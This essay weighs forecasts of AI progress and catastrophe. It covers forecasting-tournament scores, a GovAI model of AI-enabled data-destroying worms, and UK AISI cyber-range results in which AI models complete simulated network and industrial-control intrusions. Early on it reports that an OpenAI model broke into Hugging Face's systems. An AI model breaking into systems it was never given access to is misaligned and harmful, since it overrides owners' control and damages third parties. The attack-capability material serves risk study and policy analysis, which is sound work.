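Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm nobody intended, a "speculative" risk. They mean that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They argue that a company would not give a system access to important decisions until it had behaved well in less important ones.

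That argument covers only the access people choose to give. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's model for any work when the model broke into its systems in July 2026, one of the incidents that prompted KQED's *The Cybersecurity Crisis Is About More Than “Rogue AI”* (2026). Similarly, a utility that refuses to install AI agents can still be attacked by other people's. The Hugging Face breach involved no infrastructure, and the defences that stop human intruders should stop some agents too. Still, the risk from outside agents depends on how quickly the organisations running them adopt AI, and AI companies adopt new AI faster than anyone else.

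### Resilience instead of restriction

The authors want governments to concentrate on resilience, a system's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For infrastructure, this includes paying experts to find flaws in power grids and hospitals, and helping the operators repair them. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, makes the related recommendation that India update or replace the old systems in its critical infrastructure.

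Narayanan and Kapoor oppose relying on limits to who can have powerful AI, because they think such limits will fail. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and many developers release models that anyone can download. A single leak or a cheaper way of training models could expose a country that had relied on restrictions and neglected its defences. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but estimate that it would gain "a few months" at most.

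A delay of a few months would be of some use. In three months, a grid company could complete one 70-day cycle of checking and installing fixes, but replacing its old controllers takes years.

The estimate also implies a much shorter timeline than the one its authors are known for. If the estimate is right, whatever the best models can do for an attacker will be widely available within months, even if no utility has adopted AI. The outcome then depends on defences, which Kapoor and colleagues described in November 2026 as still the most neglected part of the response.

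## How accurate AI forecasts have been when checked

One way to test Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about putting a probability on an AI catastrophe is to collect forecasts and check them later, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done since 2022. Its results show fairly clearly who was right about the speed of AI progress, but much less about who is right about disasters.

### The 2022 tournament

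The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, estimated the chances that AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers would kill a large part of humanity. They also answered dozens of shorter-term questions so that at least some of their forecasts could be checked within a few years.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the results, describes the main rounds. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then debated online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated again and submitted new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the process.

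Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes for accuracy, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict what the other superforecasters and experts will say, and those who come closest score best. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. According to a summary that the Institute wrote with Rose Hadshar, the superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than the experts, but only because they were better at predicting one another. The superforecasters are a fairly small group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores may reflect how well they know one another's views more than how well they predict events.

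These were the median forecasts on AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

"Catastrophe" here means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity (roughly 800 million people) within five years. A blackout that killed 50,000 people wouldn't count, even though that is a thousand times the 50-death threshold in the Institute's 2026 survey. These figures therefore don't estimate the odds of an infrastructure disaster.

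Some participants thought that people would never give AI control of critical infrastructure because the risk would be obvious, while others thought they would because the efficiency gains would be so large. This disagreement is much like the one over slow adoption.

Four months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a result soon. It notes that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future.

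Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave more ordinary reasons. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another doubted that comment threads could settle questions this complicated. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts who took part had attended a meetup of effective altruism, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has long treated AI as a major danger, so these experts may also have been unusually worried to begin with.

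### What had come true by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. Three of the tests were MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

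The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 3.7 to 1 (8.6 to 2.3). Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1, but that exaggerates the experts' advantage. All four results came from language models improving faster than expected, and anyone who missed that was likely to be wrong on every question.

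*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier contest, run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt in mid-2021, in which professional superforecasters badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Forecasters in a follow-up contest for 2023 underestimated progress again.

The tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.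 Their better record on AI may therefore be partly due to general optimism about technology, as well as to knowledge of AI.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

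People's accuracy on the 38 questions also had no clear connection with their estimates of long-run risk. This is less surprising given what Karger and colleagues found. If worried and unworried people make similar forecasts for 2025, we can't tell from the events of 2025 which of them is right about 2100.

The benchmark results are evidence against one possible reason for being unworried, the belief that advanced AI is far away. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, while the experts gave 9%. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap between them shrank from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of their disagreement was about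 what would happen once AGI existed, which benchmark scores cannot resolve.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored in October 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

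| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
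| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical forecast was even further off. By his account, the superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have forecast well.

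The forecasts missed by very different amounts. The superforecasters' revenue figure was roughly right but came true several months early, while the researchers surveyed in December 2024 were off by nearly three decades. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He says this was partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having genuinely new ideas.

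He also thinks he misread the shape of the curve. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that rises from 2% to 4% is doubling, and a model at 10% will go to 20%. A forecaster who expects another gain of about two points will predict only 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for this, and his forecasts improved.

Todd's choice of questions probably makes the record look more one-sided than it is. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and he scored them in October. Events can show that a forecast is too low before its deadline, but they can't show that it is too high until the deadline passes. His own estimate of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by December may still prove too high. This can't account for a score of 94% where he had expected 32%, but it does make the claim about "almost everyone" less certain than it sounds.

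Most of the questions are also about what models can do and how much money they make. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

A different selection of forecasts gives almost the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete. The Ledger also grades each prediction as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true six months late counts as a miss, while Todd would call it nearly right.

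Some people known for expecting rapid progress expected too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own "AI 2027" scenario. In July, they raised that estimate to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, although it was meant to show the most likely course of events rather than a median forecast. Together, these checks suggest that progress was faster than most forecasters expected but slower than the boldest predicted.

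### How forecasters have changed their dates

The panel's members have raised their expectations. In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, they repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's likely impact by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expected level among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The superforecasters, who had underestimated progress more, raised their average by nearly twice as much. Still, 74% of participants gave a second answer within one level of their first.

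In the same wave, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The definition is strict and requires a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists.

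The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", forecasts much earlier dates. In its November 2026 update, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Before that, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, mainly because they estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

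Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions, since replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than outperforming professionals in every office job. Another part arises because the panel answered in the spring, before the autumn's mathematical results. But much of the gap is probably real disagreement between the large panel and a small team that works on fast scenarios.

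The project's dates have also moved in both directions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his AGI date from about 2027 to about 2030. They call such revisions healthy, which seems right, because forecasters who respond to evidence should sometimes move their dates later. They also say that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has little practical consequence. That may be true for national strategy, but the difference matters to a water company that needs three years to replace its controllers.

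Sarma and colleagues put little trust in any specific date, but they consider the general shift towards earlier dates a robust signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But these methods are less independent than they look, because the people who use them read one another's work. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

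### From test scores to disasters

Companies report benchmark scores many times a year, and anyone can compare them with a forecast, but Sarma and colleagues find serious problems with using them to measure ability. Models can do well on questions that leaked into their training data, and a test stops being informative once every leading model scores close to the maximum, as happened with MMLU. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which became public only on the day the company announced a model's results. This is a reason to be cautious about FrontierMath scores, but access to solutions can't explain how AI solved problems whose answers nobody knew.

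According to the review, nobody can score forecasts of AGI itself until AGI arrives, and people who are good at predicting next year's benchmark results may be bad at predicting vaguer events decades away. There is no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the technology, relative to superforecasters, who know how to forecast. Independent researchers have not systematically tested the most influential models. But the review relies on Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, which rested on misread data.

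Disasters are also harder to forecast because forecasters must estimate both when AI will be able to cause one and how likely one is after that. Suppose that AI becomes good enough at hacking to cause a $100 billion disaster at the start of 2030, and that the chance of one is 2% a year from then on.

| Ability arrives | Annual hazard after that | Chance of a disaster before 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2% | 10% |
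| 2028 | 2% | 13% |
| 2030 | 10% | 41% |

Being two years wrong about AI progress changes the answer by about three percentage points, while being wrong about the hazard changes it by 31. The scored forecasts are almost entirely about AI progress. Neither Todd's scoring nor the tournament's tests estimates of the hazard, which depends on how many people want to cause such a disaster, how well operators defend themselves, and luck.

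The two errors are partly linked. Better models should let more attackers succeed, so anyone who underestimated AI progress has some reason to raise their estimate of the hazard too. But defenders have the same models, and benchmark scores don't show which side will gain more from them.

Like the dates in Grace's surveys, estimates of very small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is worded. According to the discussion of the tournament's results, members of the public put the probability of extinction about a million times lower when the question used odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. One of the Institute's staff replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected by the wording, but the tournament had not tested this.

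### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

There is very little good evidence on how accurate forecasts are over decades. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that people usually argue for or against such forecasts by listing a few that succeeded or failed, and that a proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce a result.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses one of the few suitable sets of old forecasts. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose research led to the idea of superforecasters, had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. The second group also forecast changes to national borders. The last of the 25-year periods ended in 2022, so the researchers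 could then score all the forecasts.

On nuclear weapons, specialists forecast more accurately than other well-educated people, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for non-specialists, and both groups' errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

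The study shows that useful forecasts 25 years ahead are at least sometimes possible. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that only four of the 13 participants in 1988 were specialists, that participants spent about a minute on each country, and that the researchers chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance.

An AI-driven infrastructure disaster seems more like the border questions, and may be even harder to forecast. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs years of work and large plants that specialists can monitor in satellite photographs, whereas a new hacking ability can arrive with a single model. The weaknesses of old control systems change slowly, though, so it may be easier to predict which systems an attack would damage than when it will happen.

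Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether people's forecasts for different periods were consistent. If the yearly risk stays the same, a 10% chance over five years implies 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower figures for the longer periods than a constant risk implies. If people who forecast AI disasters do the same, their figures for 2050 will be too low compared with their figures for 2030.

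The result most relevant to catastrophes concerns nuclear war. In 1997 the specialists gave it an average chance of 5% within ten years, while the others gave it 13%. No nuclear war happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, at 0.85 against 0.73. A good forecasting record can therefore depend heavily on no catastrophe having happened during the period it covers.

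For this reason, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for cataclysms. If the event happens, the penalty is −ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave it. Suppose a disaster happens after one forecaster said 2% and another said 0.1%. Their Brier scores are 0.960 and 0.998, almost the same. Their logarithmic scores are 3.9 and 6.9. A forecaster who had said 0% would receive an infinite penalty.

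## A 2025 forecast of when AI would put the strongest cyberattacks within wider reach

Scores for past forecasts are little help in estimating the annual hazard of a disaster. That requires a way to get from what an AI model can do to how much harm people would do with it. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) tried this for one kind of cyberattack. They work at GovAI, a nonprofit that researches how to govern advanced AI, and ran a survey for the report with the Forecasting Research Institute. The report gives a date by which AI might reach a dangerous level of ability and estimates how much extra damage would follow each year.

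### The skill that most attackers lack

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another, so its author doesn't have to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti consider only worms that wipe, scramble or corrupt data on large numbers of computers, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017.

Building a large worm takes several skills, and Halstead and Righetti argue that the ability to develop an "elite exploit" is far scarcer than the rest. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of a computer, and most are too limited for a large worm. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit elite if it works remotely on more than 10 million systems, needs no action by the victim, and gives the attacker at least an administrator's control. The people they surveyed broadly agreed that developing one is much harder than the other tasks, often by a factor of ten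 or more.

The best evidence for this is a leak in April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits that the U.S. National Security Agency had developed in secret. By the end of June, both WannaCry and NotPetya had used them. The people behind those worms could evidently do everything else the attacks required. But Western governments blame both attacks on states, so the leak doesn't show that a lone hacker could have managed the rest.

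Older history helps fill that gap. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Then security improved, and the recent major attacks have come from states. Halstead and Righetti conclude that plenty of people would still be willing to release a worm but no longer can. That is plausible, though some may have lost interest instead. Criminals have since found ways to make money from break-ins, and a worm that destroys data at random earns its author very little.

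The report leaves out attacks on physical equipment, on the grounds that they depend on a much broader set of skills. It cites a former CIA director's estimate that the Stuxnet operation, including building centrifuges to practise on, cost $1–2 billion. A data-destroying worm costs several orders of magnitude less. An AI that supplied one missing skill would therefore help a worm's author much more than someone trying to wreck a turbine. A worm could still cause an infrastructure disaster, because hospitals and payment systems can't work for long without their data. The report's dollar figures exclude deaths. They also exclude worms that can rewrite themselves as they spread, which AI might make easier to build.

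### A quarter of moderately skilled hackers

Halstead and Righetti call their capability threshold "Elite Exploit Uplift". AI reaches it when a study finds that access to the best models enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. A moderately skilled hacker here is a professional who is broadly capable in computer security and might spend a few weeks and up to $10,000 on an ordinary operation.

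The survey roughly estimates that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 such people. If a quarter of them gained the skill, that would be 2,500 to 25,000 people. By the same estimate, only about 15 to 55 attackers in the world, nearly all of them states, belong to the two most capable classes.

This threshold is better than most because researchers could test it by recruiting a few dozen hackers, giving them the model and counting how many succeeded. But the study would be slow and expensive, and every success would give a participant a dangerous exploit.

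Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people, choosing experts who were available and fairly easy to reach, and paid participants about $700 on average. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts replied. In the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and only 4 experts replied. Anthropic published a report on hackers' misuse of its models between the two waves, and participants could revise their answers in the second. Respondents received a 16-page version of the GovAI report with the authors' own probabilities removed to avoid influencing them.

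The median expert forecast that AI would reach the threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, but the 2025 groups are too small to make much of the reversal. With eight experts, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, and with four it is halfway between the second and third, so one more expert who expected faster progress could have moved the expert median by years.

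Both dates are estimates of when many more people would be able to launch a very destructive worm, not of when an attack would happen. That makes them closer to plausibility dates.

### From ability to expected damage

To estimate the damage, Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. For each class, estimate capability, the chance that a member could launch a major worm within the next year if they wanted to.
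2. Estimate willingness, the chance that at least one member of the class would want to.
3. Multiply the two to get *p*, the chance that the class attacks.
4. Multiply together the chances that each class does *not* attack, and subtract the result from 1. This gives the chance of at least one attack.
5. Multiply by the damage, *D*, that an attack would do.

In symbols:

expected damage = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)] × *D*

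They do this once assuming AI improves no further and once assuming it reaches the threshold. The difference between the two results is the damage the new ability adds.

Here is an illustration with only three classes and a cost of $10 billion per attack. All the percentages are invented.

| Attackers | Willing | Able, before | Chance of attack, before | Able, after | Chance of attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
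| Lone hackers | 80% | 1% | 0.8% | 25% | 20% |
| Criminal groups | 30% | 10% | 3% | 50% | 15% |
| Leading states | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| At least one of them | | | 8.6% | | 35.4% |

Expected damage rises from $0.86 billion a year to $3.54 billion, so AI adds about $2.7 billion. (Adding up the last column would give 40%, which is too high because it counts a year with two attacks twice.) The states contribute nothing to the increase because they could already carry out such attacks. Nearly all of the increase comes from people who had the motive but lacked the skill, the group David Clark described to Pew in 2014.

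Using their real estimates, Halstead and Righetti find that reaching the threshold would add roughly $1–10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. They also asked respondents to estimate the overall risk directly, in case the model left out something important. The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled if AI had reached the threshold. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

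The second dollar figure is larger partly because it includes every attack in the year, while the model covers only the first. A first attack could frighten companies into improving their security or inspire imitators, and Halstead and Righetti did not estimate which effect would be stronger.

### How much weight the dollar figures can bear

Expected damage is an average over good and bad years, and different risks can have the same average. A 10% chance of a $10 billion attack and a 1% chance of a $100 billion attack both come to $1 billion a year, but only the second attack could pass the Forecasting Research Institute's financial threshold for a catastrophe.

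Halstead and Righetti believe an attack of that size is possible. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion, well below the $8 billion that Eling cites, and that NotPetya cost about $10 billion. But WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. They estimate that with modest changes, either attack could have cost something like $100 billion.

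This possibility seems to account for much of the estimated risk. If total expected annual damage rises at most fivefold and reaches tens of billions of dollars, it must start at $2 billion or more. By GovAI's figures, the two worms of 2017 cost a total of $11 billion, or $1.1 billion a year over a decade. Respondents who expected more than that even without better AI were presumably allowing for an attack much worse than any so far. A 2% annual chance of a $100 billion worm would by itself add $2 billion a year. Allowing for such an attack may be sensible, but past losses can't confirm the estimate.

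The model could also badly understate the risk from lone hackers, the group at the centre of the threshold, because it doesn't account for how many of them there are. It multiplies the capability of a typical member of a class by the willingness of the class as a whole. Suppose that ten lone hackers want to release a worm and that each has a 25% chance of being able to. The chance that at least one of them can is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, but multiplying 25% by near-certain willingness gives only about 25%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge in a footnote that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

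Other assumptions push the estimate up. The model assumes that AI doesn't help defenders, although the same ability would help software makers find and repair flaws first. It also assumes that anyone can download the AI and use it without safeguards. The survey covered two alternatives, one in which companies keep the AI on their own computers behind safeguards, and one in which trusted defenders get it four months before everybody else. The median respondent thought either would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted that four months would be enough.

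Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat their numbers as a guide to the order of magnitude. At that level of precision, their estimates broadly agree with those of the experts and superforecasters. But all three groups worked from the same fragmentary evidence, and the experts and superforecasters had read a shortened version of Halstead and Righetti's report, so their agreement supports the estimates less than agreement among three independent groups would.

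### Claude Mythos and the first two ranges

The second wave of the survey closed in January 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested it on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks used to measure how far an attacker can get.

The first, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small company's network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to complete all of them. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time.

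The Last Ones had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that nobody yet knew how it would do against well-defended ones.

The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system, so it is more relevant to power and water. Mythos failed to complete it in April because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could handle industrial controllers.

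That limit lasted about five weeks. On 13 May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* presents that result as part of a wider trend. AISI thinks that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and independent work. If so, a company could build a model that is good at hacking without intending to.

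| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | none |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
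| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos had been equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would have produced a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes more than a third of the time. The first success on a range is more informative than the exact rate, because it shows that the model can sometimes complete every step in sequence, and an attacker who fails can try again.

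Later evidence from industrial equipment supports the same conclusion. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen ran AI models through eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory, and the models met every objective. In one case, a model went from a foothold at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells security services, and a laboratory is much simpler than a working power station. Even so, together with Cooling Tower, the result weakens one of the GovAI report's reasons for setting physical attacks aside, which is that they require many different skills. That requirement protects infrastructure less if a single model has most of those skills.

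### Whether Mythos was a break with the trend

Anthropic had presented Mythos as a leap, but sceptics suspected it was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that its launch had not led to a disaster. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two halves of the elite-exploit problem, finding flaws and writing code to use them.

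Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests into one index of exploit writing and puts Mythos about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Sceptics could reasonably have missed Mythos's lead, because some early comparisons used a weaker version of it and both models were already near the maximum score on several tests.

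Epoch AI could not tell how much AI's ability to find flaws had changed. The number of serious flaws on record for May at 21 well-known organisations was more than three and a half times the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

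The first finding matters more for GovAI's threshold. Halstead and Righetti say that when they ran their survey, AI models were already strong at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits. Exploit writing has since improved the most.

Seven months is also a modest lead when the forecast dates were three to five years away. The speed of the underlying trend matters more. AISI tracks the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models were exceeding even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over three years, doubling every 8 months multiplies the length about 23 times, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies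 it about 200 times. If the faster pace continued, a respondent in December 2025 who relied on AISI's latest figure would have greatly underestimated what models could do by 2029.

### Zero Energy

The obvious objection to the spring results was that the networks were poorly defended. AISI built its hardest range, "Zero Energy", to find out how much difference stronger security would make. It simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted attack route.

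On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken in on every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. At the 95% confidence level, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of 78% or more.

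The models received a goal but no hints, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in headlines presumably came from an unusually quick run. A moderately skilled hacker, whom GovAI defines as having a budget of up to $10,000, could afford these runs.

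Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against helping with hacking.
- Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them.
- The computers lacked the most recent software fixes, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

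In other ways, the simulated company was harder to attack than a real one, because it had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old equipment found on most real networks. AISI also thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. Many of the water systems that American inspectors found breaking basic security rules are probably easier targets than Zero Energy, and a large bank with a security team on duty all night is probably a harder one.

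AISI underestimated the pace of progress, even though it had built the test and followed the trend more closely than almost anyone. It had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### Whether 2029 and 2031 were too late

Halstead and Righetti write that both medians "now appear conservative", meaning too late. They do not think that AI has met the threshold, because when they wrote, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. They had not studied Mythos's exploit-writing in depth, but they find it hard to rule out that an equally good model would qualify if it were free to download and had no safeguards.

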